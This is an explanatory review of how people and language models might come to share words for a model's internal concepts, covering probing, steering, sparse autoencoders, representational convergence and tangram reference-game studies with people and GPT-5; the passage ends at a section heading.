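# Building a Shared Vocabulary Between People and AI Systems for a Model's Internal Concepts

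## What are a model's internal concepts, and do people already have words for them?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To predict well, it has to draw distinctions, such as between a safe dose of a painkiller and a dangerous one. Some of these distinctions match ordinary words, while others may match a word only roughly or not match any. People who oversee such models want to talk about these distinctions, and want a model's statements about them to mean what they seem to mean. For that they need a shared vocabulary of words that reliably pick out the same internal concept for the person and the model. Work on this problem draws on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and on the psychology of how people settle on names for things in conversation.

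An internal concept here means a distinction that a model represents in its activations and uses to produce its output. Both conditions matter because researchers can often show that a model represents a distinction without showing that the model uses it.

### Activations, directions and a small example

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely has a meaning of its own. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that single neurons in language models seldom track any one notion, and that the meaningful units are more plausibly patterns across many neurons.

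If we treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a pattern in which some entries rise and others fall in fixed proportions is a direction in that space. For example, suppose activations had only three entries and averaged (2, 1, 0) over passages about calm characters and (0, 1, 1) over passages about everyone else. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, −1), a candidate direction for "calm". To score a new activation, we multiply each entry by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results. The activation (3, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and (0, 5, 2) scores 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, so only the first passage looks calm. The middle entry doesn't affect either score because the direction's middle entry is 0.

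Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived one vector for each of 171 English emotion words from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word and averaged its activations over those stories. They then subtracted the average across emotions and removed patterns that also dominate emotionally neutral text.

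They then used the vectors in two ways. The first was as probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the model's activations, to score new text. When the team changed only the number of milligrams in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, the emotion scores shifted with the dose. The second was steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs to see what changes. The team asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

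The steering result matters because a successful probe shows less than it seems to. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated four published probing analyses (for place, time, pain and emotion) with static word embeddings in place of a model's activations. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each item, so no language model processed the sentence. The averages still predicted where places are on the globe with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 (1 would be perfect, and probes on Llama-2 reach about 0.9). They also did well at distinguishing twelve emotions in stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. The emotion test applied the method of Sofroniew and colleagues to newly generated stories, so it bears on their probe result but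 not on their steering result.

Both uses start from a word that somebody already has. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, the *d*s are directions that stay the same for every input, and the *f*s say how strongly each direction is present. The *f*s cannot be negative, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any one activation. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the activation has entries. The price is that the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another a little. Only afterwards does someone look at the texts on which a given *f* is high and propose a label.

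Sparse autoencoders find features before anyone names them, but people still need words to interpret those features. *Position* (2025), which favors using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and it specifies concepts through descriptions in natural language. By that definition, a direction that nobody can describe is uninterpretable, however much the model's output depends on it. There is also evidence that sparse autoencoders are the less precise method. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which extends the difference-of-averages approach to 1,036 concepts, cites evidence that the resulting vectors can outperform sparse autoencoder features at detecting concepts and at steering. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when researchers alter the meaning of a text in controlled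 ways, the change in which features are active does not match the change in human concepts. This makes it harder to find concepts that have no name yet, because researchers must name a concept before they can use the difference-of-averages approach, which performs better on that evidence.

### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) explicitly assume that people and machines conceptualize the world differently, with some concepts held only by people and others only by machines. They expect that even the concepts that seem shared would differ on careful inspection.

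Their example is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose value correlated reasonably well with whether a film review was positive or negative, and they named it accordingly. Hewitt and colleagues think the label is not bad at first glance but encourages a mistake, because it invites the reader to fill in everything that "sentiment" means to a person. They would write *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that this is a machine concept with some overlap with the human one. (The subscript does not supply the meaning, of course. It marks a place where the meaning is missing, and they say themselves that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.)

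If the premise holds, interpretability becomes a communication problem. People have to refer to machine concepts and convey human concepts to machines. When people have this kind of problem with each other, they coin words. Chess players, for example, have "fork" and "pin" because discussing a game without them would take too long.

A useful new word is general enough to be used often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table would be too specific to use again, while "thing" applies everywhere and tells the listener almost nothing. Words that stay in use vary widely between these extremes, and Hewitt and colleagues give "doomscroll" as a precise example and "vibe" as a vague one. They place existing research on the same scale. A complete trace of a network's arithmetic is like the word for the chairs, and a purely behavioral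 test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, is like "thing". A good word for a model's concept would apply in many contexts and still tell an overseer something about what the model will do. It would also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues largely grant that ordinary language can already describe anything, given enough sentences. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and do not combine. This is true, but they seem to concede more than they acknowledge. If a description is always available, then new words are a convenience, perhaps a very great one, and the title of their paper overstates the case. New words are necessary only if some concepts cannot be described in existing ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these "alien concepts", machine concepts that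 cannot effectively be translated into human terms. It conjectures that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behavior, and treats the whole field as resting on this conjecture. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were new to people but not alien in this sense.

### How much overlap is there?

Another reply to Hewitt and colleagues is that the gap between human and model concepts will close by itself as models improve. They doubt this because they expect systems with superhuman abilities to be harder to understand. Most of the evidence on convergence compares models with other models rather than with people.

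The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one handles images and another handles text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the apparent likeness is an artifact of measurement. They ran 1,024 captioned images through pairs of models, with pictures going into one and captions into the other. One measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbors in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. For unrelated models, about 1 percent of the neighbors (10 in 1,023) would match by chance. Other measures compare the overall layout of all the points. On these, the chance score rises with the number of values in each activation, so large models can look alike merely because they are large.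 Picking the best match among many pairs of layers raises the chance score further.

Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which caption went with which picture, and counted only the similarity above it. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on linear CKA, a standard layout measure, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbors. More capable models therefore do agree more on which items are close together, but the wider claim of global convergence is in doubt. Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction can itself remove the effect, and that global convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares only language models, reports that untrained networks are more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on its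 measure. This suggests that a good part of the similarity comes from shared architecture.

Agreement about neighbors might be enough for naming, since much of using a word correctly is grouping the right things together, but people have to share that agreement. A common test is the odd-one-out task, in which participants see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. After a few million choices, researchers compute a small set of dimensions that would account for them. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such judgments from models on 1,854 objects. They recovered 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that were similar, though not identical, to human ones. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to *The Representational Alignment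 Hypothesis* (2026), and both are now several generations old.

A model's dimensions can be similar to human ones overall and still differ in ways that are easy to miss. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, ran the task on an image classifier and compared its dimensions with human ones one by one. Overall similarity was moderate (a correlation of 0.55), and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", but it was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and wire mesh, presumably because those often appear in photographs of animals. The usual checks, which used heat maps, computer-generated images and edited photographs, had missed such mismatches and broadly supported the labels that people gave to the network's dimensions.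 The mismatch appeared only when the researchers looked for pictures on which person and network disagreed.

That study concerns vision, as does *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025), which examined more than 200,000 dimensions across many image networks. Most appeared in only one network, but a small subset recurred in nearly all of them, and those were also the ones that matched activity in the human visual cortex.

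*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) is the clearest recent comparison of language models with people. It gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a task that psychologists had given to people, which was to list the properties or situations that come to mind for an abstract noun such as "justice". It sorted the answers into categories (bodily experience, emotion, social life, verbal association) and compared the mix for each of 293 nouns. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, but no model's correlation with the human answers exceeded 0.37, and bigger models did no better. The models' answers relied on verbal association, included little about feelings, and resembled one another much more than they resembled people's answers.

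The same team then asked models to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch or morality. The best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.89, and this time larger models did better. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also finds that ratings become more human-like with scale, though unevenly across dimensions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) locates the shortfall in features tied to the senses and movement. Models answer much as people do when the question supplies the human category, as it did here but not in the earlier task, so an overseer who checks a word by asking about it in human terms will probably overestimate how much is shared. These tests measure output, however, so they show the concepts only indirectly.

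### People do not fully share concepts either

People often mean different things by the same word, although all these comparisons treat "the human concept" as one thing. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked roughly 1,800 Americans questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", using either ten animals or ten politicians. They asked each question twice. A person's two answers matched 88 percent of the time, but two randomly chosen people agreed only 50 percent of the time. By grouping participants by their pattern of answers, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. For animals, the chance that two people share a meaning ranged from about 14 to 70 percent, depending on the word.

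Hardly any participants noticed how much their answers differed from other people's. At most levels of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of others would answer as they did, even on questions where almost nobody did.

A shared vocabulary doesn't require identical concepts. People with different ideas of what a finch is can still talk about finches without trouble. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on the concept, and draws on a distinction between knowing how a word connects to other words and being able to apply it to things. A person or a model could be good at one and poor at the other. For oversight, the word has to pick out the right thing in the cases that matter. Marti and colleagues' work suggests that people's sense that they agree is poor evidence that a word does this.

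### Grounding, and what an overseer cannot see

People understand each other partly because they check as they talk. They ask "the small one?", nod, and repair misunderstandings. Psychologists of language call this grounding, the process by which partners in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. In AI and cognitive science, the word also means connecting symbols to the world or to bodily experience, which is the sense used in the titles of the papers by Chlapanis and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. From here on, "grounding" means only the conversational process.

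The standard way to study how people form shared names is the reference game. One player describes a target, often an abstract figure such as a tangram, and the other must pick it out from a set or reconstruct it from the description alone. Success is easy to score, and researchers can track how the players settle on a name over repeated rounds.

Such a pair ends up with a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between the two partners to see and name the thing in a certain way. The pact doesn't extend to a new partner. A convention, such as the word "finch", holds across a whole community and outlasts any one pair. An overseer and a model that settle on a term during one conversation have at best a pact. The term would have to become a convention for many auditors to use it in their reports.

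In a game with drawings, both players can look at the drawings. If the listener picks the wrong one, the speaker can point to the right one, and an experimenter can see who made the mistake. An overseer can't point to a model's concept in the same way. The activation is available, but only as several thousand numbers. Probes and sparse autoencoders can help interpret it, but a person or model chose their labels, which may fit no better than "animal" fitted the cages. The model can also describe the concept in words, but that description is more output from the system being examined, and the overseer can't check it against the concept itself.

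## How do two people come to share a name for something that has none?

Tangram figures are silhouettes made by arranging the same seven flat pieces, and most have no usual name. According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), two people who see the same silhouette often describe it in very different ways. The figures are useful for studying how people come to share a name because two people can't rely on a word they both already use.

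### The tangram task

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated two students with an opaque screen between them and gave each the same twelve figures on cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had them in a random order. Going position by position, the director had to get the matcher to put the cards in the same order. Both could talk as much as they liked. After each round the experimenters told them which positions were wrong and reshuffled the cards. Each of the eight pairs played six rounds in about 25 minutes, and only 2 percent of the cards were misplaced.

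In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round he called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. He dropped the questioning tone in the third round and the mention of arms in the fourth, and in the last round he said only "the ice skater". The name for another figure developed less directly, from an angel flying away with two arms to "the flying one" in the third round and finally to "the angel".

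Directors also moved from "a person" to "the person." They always described the figures in the first round, but from the second round on they mostly used definite phrases, taking for granted that their partner already saw the figure that way. In a pilot experiment with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" straight away. Both players had equal access to the pictures in both experiments, so the difference was that the tangram players at first lacked a shared way of seeing the figures.

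The ice skater was an easy case because that director needed only one turn in each round. More often, the two partners worked out the description together. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh", and he added that the rabbit was asleep with its ears and head pointing down. Another director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left. The matcher asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed, and in the next round he used her description instead of his own. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat this as a single process in which one partner presents a description and both partners repair, expand or replace it until they both accept it. The first and last rounds compare as follows.

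| For each figure placed | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Words the director used | 41 | 8 |
| Turns the director took | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Director names the figure and matcher simply accepts | 18% | 84% |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Matcher adds a detail and asks if it is right | 37% | 2% |
| Matcher offers a different description | 10% | 0% |
| Director checks again after the matcher has accepted | 35% | 5% |

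Directors' descriptions got shorter from round to round even though every round began with all twelve cards, which is evidence that they weren't saying less only because fewer cards remained. Within a round, having fewer cards left does shorten descriptions, since the last card hardly needs describing. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position, but in the sixth round the decline was only 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the decline should have been equally steep in both rounds if the number of remaining cards were the whole explanation. This is weaker evidence than the fall from round to round, because an eight-word description has little left to cut, whatever the explanation.

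The names that lasted mostly described the figure as a whole. Directors often began with a likeness ("a candle that's burning") and then listed geometric parts so the matcher could find the right card. By the sixth round, 77 percent of the definite references used a likeness alone. A likeness is quick to say and easy to remember, but it leaves out most of the details that helped the partners agree on it.

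### What the listener's feedback does

Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had studied the same shortening in the 1960s. In their best-known example, speakers gradually shortened "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "martini". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that in these studies speakers shortened their phrases only if their listeners could speak in return, and that people who talked into a tape recorder shortened them less. This suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the shortening.

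*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analyzed a much larger experiment, in which 83 pairs played over text chat. The director described one target at a time, the matcher clicked on a figure, and then both saw whether the click was right. Directors shortened their next description of that figure more after a correct click than after an error. Their descriptions of other figures right after a correct click showed no such pattern, so the cause wasn't a general change in mood or attention.

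The matchers' messages were less informative about accuracy. In the first round 75 percent of matchers sent at least one message, often a question, but in the last round only 4 percent did. In the first round, matchers made errors on 20 percent of the trials where they wrote something and 23 percent of those where they didn't, which isn't a statistically significant difference. They may have asked more about the harder figures, which would hide some benefit of asking. Still, a director couldn't have inferred much about a matcher's understanding from whether the matcher wrote something, and would have had to wait for the matcher to click.

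As directors shortened their descriptions, they tended to drop whole phrases at a time, and they kept nouns more than any other kind of word. For each first description, the researchers picked the word that the director had used for the fewest other figures. That word was still there in the last round about 24 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 to 6.6 percent for a word picked at random. So a good name depends partly on the other figures, and "rabbit" is a good name for a figure if none of the others looks like a rabbit.

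Over the rounds, each pair's descriptions became more consistent, while the descriptions of different pairs grew further apart. The researchers compared descriptions by averaging the static embeddings (fixed word vectors) of their content words. Several pairs called one figure a "ghost", while others called it an "angel" or "flying". A director might first describe a figure as a person raising their arms like a choir singer, and later say only "choir singer".

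Hawkins, Frank and Goodman offer two explanations for this divergence. Directors may arrive with a favorite label and spend the early rounds making sure their partner understands it. Or they may have no firm idea at first, try something, and stick with whatever works. The explanations differ in whether the pair adopts the director's existing way of seeing the figure or develops one partly through the exchange. The results rule out a single label that everyone prefers, but they don't show which explanation is right.

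### Grounding: how much evidence is enough?

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) turn these observations into a general account of conversation. Partners rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that each believes the other shares. Saying something is not enough to add it to the common ground. In their opening example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On this account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question the first time, because Barbara had not understood him.

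Every contribution to a conversation has two phases. First a speaker presents something, and then the partner gives evidence of having understood it. The partner may have failed to notice that anyone spoke, noticed without catching the words, caught the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or understood. The speaker can't see which of these happened and has to judge from the evidence.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence of understanding, so people look for positive signs. Clark and Brennan describe three common ones: an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", a next turn that fits, and continued attention. These signs vary a good deal in strength. Anyone can say "uh huh" at the right moment, but it's harder to give a fitting answer to a question they have misunderstood. When it matters who or what a word refers to, people use stronger methods, such as pointing at the thing or describing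 it in their own words. For example, when one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the other asks whether that means Joe Wright.

Clark and Brennan argue that some evidence of understanding needs no acknowledgment of its own. If every "uh huh" needed an "uh huh" in reply, the replies would go on forever and no conversation could get past its first sentence. A fitting next turn avoids this because it shows understanding of the last remark while also moving the conversation on.

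Partners stop checking their understanding when they believe they understand each other well enough for their current purposes. Someone who needs to drive to a house tonight will want more certainty about the directions than someone making small talk about where people live. Partners can also differ over how much is enough. A father explaining a machine to a five-year-old may keep testing the child's understanding long after the child feels sure of it. Like the father, an overseer who wants to rely on a word for a model's internal concept needs a higher standard, and a conversation in which the word causes no trouble may meet only the lower one.

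How people check also depends on how much effort checking takes. Clark and Brennan propose that partners minimize their joint effort rather than the speaker's alone. This explains why a director says "the person ice skating that has two arms?" when more thought might have produced a better phrase. He doesn't know what she will accept, and asking her takes less work overall. Such checks take more effort when typed. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study by Philip Cohen in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump, by telephone or by keyboard. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask their partners to identify a part before going on. People mostly type to language models, so they may check less than they would in speech.

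The wish to save effort can also leave misunderstandings uncorrected. A listener who rejects a description adds turns to the conversation, may offend the speaker, and may reveal her own ignorance. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think this encourages listeners to put up with gaps in their understanding and sometimes to pretend to understand. In the tangram task, the cards would show the mistake a few minutes later, but many conversations have no such check.

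### Pacts, priming and new partners

Lexical entrainment is the tendency of partners in a conversation to settle on the same words for the same things. It happens with tangrams and also with objects that already have ordinary names, which Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark studied in 1996 using pictures. When the cards included several kinds of shoe, "shoe" was too vague, so people said something like "loafer". The experimenters then changed the cards so that only one shoe was left and "shoe" would have been enough. People often kept saying "loafer" even though it now gave more information than necessary, especially if they had already used it many times with that partner.

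Brennan and Clark argued that "loafer" persists because it is tied to a way of seeing the object that both people have accepted, which they called a conceptual pact. Going back to "shoe" would save no effort and might make the listener wonder whether the speaker means something else. Speakers were more likely to return to the simpler word with a new partner, as this account predicts.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found the same thing with tangrams. After six rounds, they replaced the matcher with someone who had heard none of the earlier conversation. The directors went back to long descriptions instead of trying their short labels on the newcomer, then shortened the descriptions again over the next six rounds. Misunderstandings stayed rare (about 2.3 percent), so the directors seem to have adjusted before anything went wrong.

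Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a simpler mechanism in 2004. Hearing a word makes the word, its grammar and its meaning easier to retrieve, so partners copy each other automatically, without keeping track of what the other knows. Pickering and Garrod argue that this copying spreads from words to meanings, until the two people represent the situation in much the same way. This explains well why entrainment is quick and takes little effort. It also predicts that people will keep using a word that is more specific than necessary, since the word they used last comes to mind first.

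Priming alone doesn't easily explain why the director drops a label when he gets a new partner. He has just said "the ice skater" several times, so the label should be as easy to retrieve as ever. The results on feedback are also hard to explain by priming alone, because a label that has just failed is as fresh in memory as one that has just succeeded.

Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested the two explanations, pacts and priming, on listeners. A speaker first used the same name for an object several times. Then either that speaker or a new one referred to the object again, with the old name or a new one. Listeners were slow to find the object when the original speaker switched to a new name for no apparent reason, but not when the new speaker used the new name, although it was just as unfamiliar. This difference supports pacts, but listeners understood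 the old name about as quickly from either speaker, as priming predicts.

Priming probably explains much of people's word choice from moment to moment, while some memory of who agreed to what affects it when the partner changes. Priming could also explain the effect of changing partners, since a partner's face or voice might bring back the words used with that person without any reasoning about what the person knows. The new-partner experiments don't exclude this. The difference between priming and agreement matters because two people can copy each other's words without having agreed on anything.

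### From a pair to a community

If names belong to pairs, how does a community ever come to share them? Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, offer a mathematical account. It starts from a standard model of how a speaker chooses a wording *u* to pick out an object *o*:

*U*(*u*; *o*) = (1 − *w*) · log *L*(*o* | *u*) − *w* · *c*(*u*)

Here *L*(*o* | *u*) is the probability that the listener will pick the right object on hearing the words, *c*(*u*) is the effort of saying them, and *w* is the weight the speaker gives to brevity. The speaker tends to choose the wording with the highest *U*.

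Suppose that *w* is 0.05 and that each word counts as 1 unit of effort. The director thinks that "ice skater" would work 40 percent of the time and a 15-word description 90 percent of the time. Using natural logarithms, the label scores −0.97 and the description −0.85, so he uses the description. If the exchanges go well and he comes to think that "ice skater" would work 80 percent of the time, its score rises to −0.31. The description can't score better than −0.75 even if it is certain to work, so he now uses the label.

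In the standard model everyone shares one fixed dictionary, so the director's estimate would never change. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues instead assume that the speaker is uncertain what words mean to each partner. The speaker keeps separate beliefs about each partner and a general expectation about what people mean, and updates both. With a stranger, the speaker starts from the general expectation. One partner who understands "ice skater" barely changes that expectation, because that partner may be unusual. After several such partners, the speaker begins to expect that the next person will understand the phrase too.

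The theory therefore predicts that speakers will return to long descriptions after the first change of partner, but less so with each later change. An earlier study by Nicolas Fay and colleagues found a similar pattern. People in groups of eight played a drawing game in pairs until everyone had played with everyone else in their group. At first they started afresh with each new partner, but later their opening drawings gradually became more like the simplified ones they had settled on with earlier partners. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues point out that the study had only four groups and that the similarity between drawings is hard to measure. They ran a larger web experiment using words and also report that people gradually began to use names from earlier partnerships with strangers.

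This suggests that when people build a shared vocabulary about models, one overseer's long experience with a term is a poor substitute for several people's shorter experience, because only trying the term with a new partner shows whether anyone else can use it.

### Outsiders and overconfidence

The final labels in these games can be as short as notes people write for themselves, and they often mean nothing to someone who missed the beginning. Listening from the beginning helps, but only partly. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, overhearers listened to tangram conversations and tried to arrange the same figures. They did worse than the matchers, even when they had heard every word.

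Overhearers did worse than matchers, which suggests that understanding takes more than decoding the words. Schober and Clark called the view that decoding is enough the autonomous view, and *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas et al., 2000) describes it as one in which a speaker delivers polished monologues to a passive listener. A matcher can stop the director when a description makes no sense to her, and the director then says whatever she needs. An overhearer may be puzzled at a different point, which the other two pass over because neither has trouble there. An auditor who reads transcripts of someone else's conversations with a model is in the overhearer's position.

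The people in the conversation can also misjudge how well it is going. In a 2002 study by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, speakers tried to convey one meaning of a sentence that had two, then judged whether the listener had understood it. They overestimated how often they had succeeded. Presumably a sentence sounds clearer to someone who already knows what it is supposed to mean.

This fits Marti and colleagues' finding that people greatly overestimate how many others share their concepts. The two errors would reinforce each other, because a speaker who assumes the listener has the same concept has less reason to check that they were understood. The tangram game limits these errors by revealing the right answers after every round or click, while Keysar and Henly's speakers had to rely on their own impression.

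### Does the same word mean the same concept?

Success in a tangram game shows that a name picks out the right card from twelve, but not that both players mean the same thing by it. The director may call a figure "the ice skater" because of the leg at the back, while the matcher recognizes it by the arms in front. As long as no other card has either feature, the matcher will choose correctly every time and neither player will notice the difference. They would discover it only if someone added a figure with the leg but not the arms.

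Two people can also share a referent without sharing a concept. One of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs never agreed on how to see a certain figure, and they referred to it as "your monk" and "my machine-gun". Each knew which card the other meant, which was enough for the game.

To find out whether conversation brings people's concepts closer together, experimenters have to test them on something other than the agreed word. In a 1998 study by Arthur Markman and Valerie Makin, pairs of people built LEGO models together, which required them to refer to the pieces, and then each person sorted the pieces into groups alone. People who had worked together sorted them more similarly than people who had not. Talking about the pieces had therefore affected how people grouped them.

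This is better evidence of a shared concept than any number of successful rounds, because each person sorted the pieces alone and the task did not depend on the labels. It still shows only that the groupings became more alike. Two people could sort one set of pieces the same way and disagree about where a new piece belongs.

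## Do people and language models form shared names with each other?

Researchers have run the same kind of game with language models that take in pictures as well as text. They compare pairs of people, pairs of copies of the same model, and pairs of a person and a model. Most of the papers use the word "convention" for a name that a single pair agrees on, but Brennan and Clark would call it a conceptual pact.

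### GPT-5 plays the tangram game

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models, and mixed pairs, running GPT-5 in October 2025. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams that looked roughly like people. They played 50 rounds in five blocks, with each figure used once per block. In each round, the director sent one description, the matcher picked a figure without asking anything, and then both saw the right answer. The partners swapped roles every round. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, plus notes on formatting. The 109 participants in the analysis didn't know whether their partner was a person.

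| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | Person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct by the end | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | between the other two |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Word overlap with the previous description, last block | 0.43 | about twice the human figure | 0.30 |
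| Descriptions that used only a likeness | 68% | 5% | 24% |

Human pairs behaved as people had in earlier tangram experiments. Model pairs overtook them, reaching 86 percent in the second block and 99 percent by the fourth, but kept sending descriptions of nearly 60 words. Mixed human-model pairs improved slowly and ended below where human pairs had started.

Overlap here is the number of distinct words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Ice skater, leg out" and "the ice skater" share two words out of five, which gives 0.4. Shortening a description lowers the score. If a director cuts a description of 20 distinct words down to six of them, the overlap is only 0.3, even though no new words were added. A pair that repeats a long description almost word for word scores much higher. The model pairs' high score therefore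 shows that they were consistent, but not that they agreed better than the human pairs.

Model pairs and mixed pairs began at almost the same accuracy and diverged later. In the mixed games, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. Jones and colleagues found that directors kept more of their wording after a correct choice than after a wrong one in every combination except GPT-5 directing a person.

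### A more humanlike style helps only a little

The mixed pairs might have failed for superficial reasons, such as GPT-5's long lists of triangles. To test this, Jones and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told GPT-5 to describe figures by what they resembled, to keep its messages very short and to shorten them further as the game went on. They refined the prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked like people's. For one figure, GPT-5 might begin with "leaping dancer" and a list of body parts, then say only "leaping dancer" by the fifth block.

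They then ran 39 mixed pairs with the old prompt, 39 with the new one and 32 human pairs. With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were as short as in human pairs. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the old prompt (p = 0.04) but still well below that of human pairs. The partners' wording didn't overlap significantly more than with the old prompt, and it overlapped less than in human pairs.

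Length was therefore not the main problem. The new prompt also removed two other differences: GPT-5 now described the figures mainly by what they resembled, and it kept more of its wording after a success. Two copies of GPT-5 with this prompt used short names and achieved high accuracy, although this analysis was not planned and the team had tuned the prompt on exactly such games. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners must already interpret the figures in similar ways, and that the ability to form shared names belongs to the pair rather than to either partner alone.

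Participants judged GPT-5 to be human 12 percent of the time with the old prompt and 59 percent with the new one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The new prompt did far more to make GPT-5 seem human than to help people and GPT-5 understand each other, so an overseer's sense that a model talks naturally is weak evidence that the two share a vocabulary.

### Looking up a name and understanding it

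Jones and colleagues reach their explanation by elimination, but other experiments give it some direct support. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) had four open models (versions of Qwen 2.5 VL, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Kimi VL) read records of human tangram games and pick which of 12 figures the next description referred to. Guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time.

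Without any record of the game, the models did only slightly better than guessing, while people who had not played it did fairly well from their first attempts. Given the earlier rounds of the same game with the right answers, the models reached about 80 percent accuracy, compared with only 30 to 50 percent when given rounds from other games. The models also did poorly when the game's record omitted the earlier descriptions of the figure in question.

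The models were therefore good at using a record of what these people had called a figure, but poor at working out why a name fit it. Models and people also tended to get different descriptions wrong. When both read the same games in the original order, their accuracy on individual descriptions correlated at only 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group.

This would explain much of what Jones and colleagues found. If a partner repeats a long description, as GPT-5 tends to, the matcher only has to find the earlier round with the same wording and choose the same figure again. When a human partner shortens the description or thinks of a better likeness, the matcher has to understand the new phrase. This remains a conjecture about GPT-5, though, because it is a stronger model than the four that Tan and colleagues tested.

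People and models do better when neither has to interpret what the target looks like. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) designed a reference game with everyday words as targets. One set was "cleaning bucket", "kitchen broom", "laundry basket" and "dustpan", and the speaker had to describe one of them without using any of the words in the set. In 200 games, a person described the targets to GPT-4o. Over six repetitions, people's descriptions became shorter, more consistent and more successful, much as they did in a pilot study with human listeners.

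That result leaves out the 36 percent of participants who kept changing their wording, apparently because some thought the rules required it. It still shows that a person and a model can settle on short names for things both can already identify. But the contrast with tangrams could have other causes, since the person was always the speaker and there were only four targets.

### Baskets, free conversation and falling accuracy

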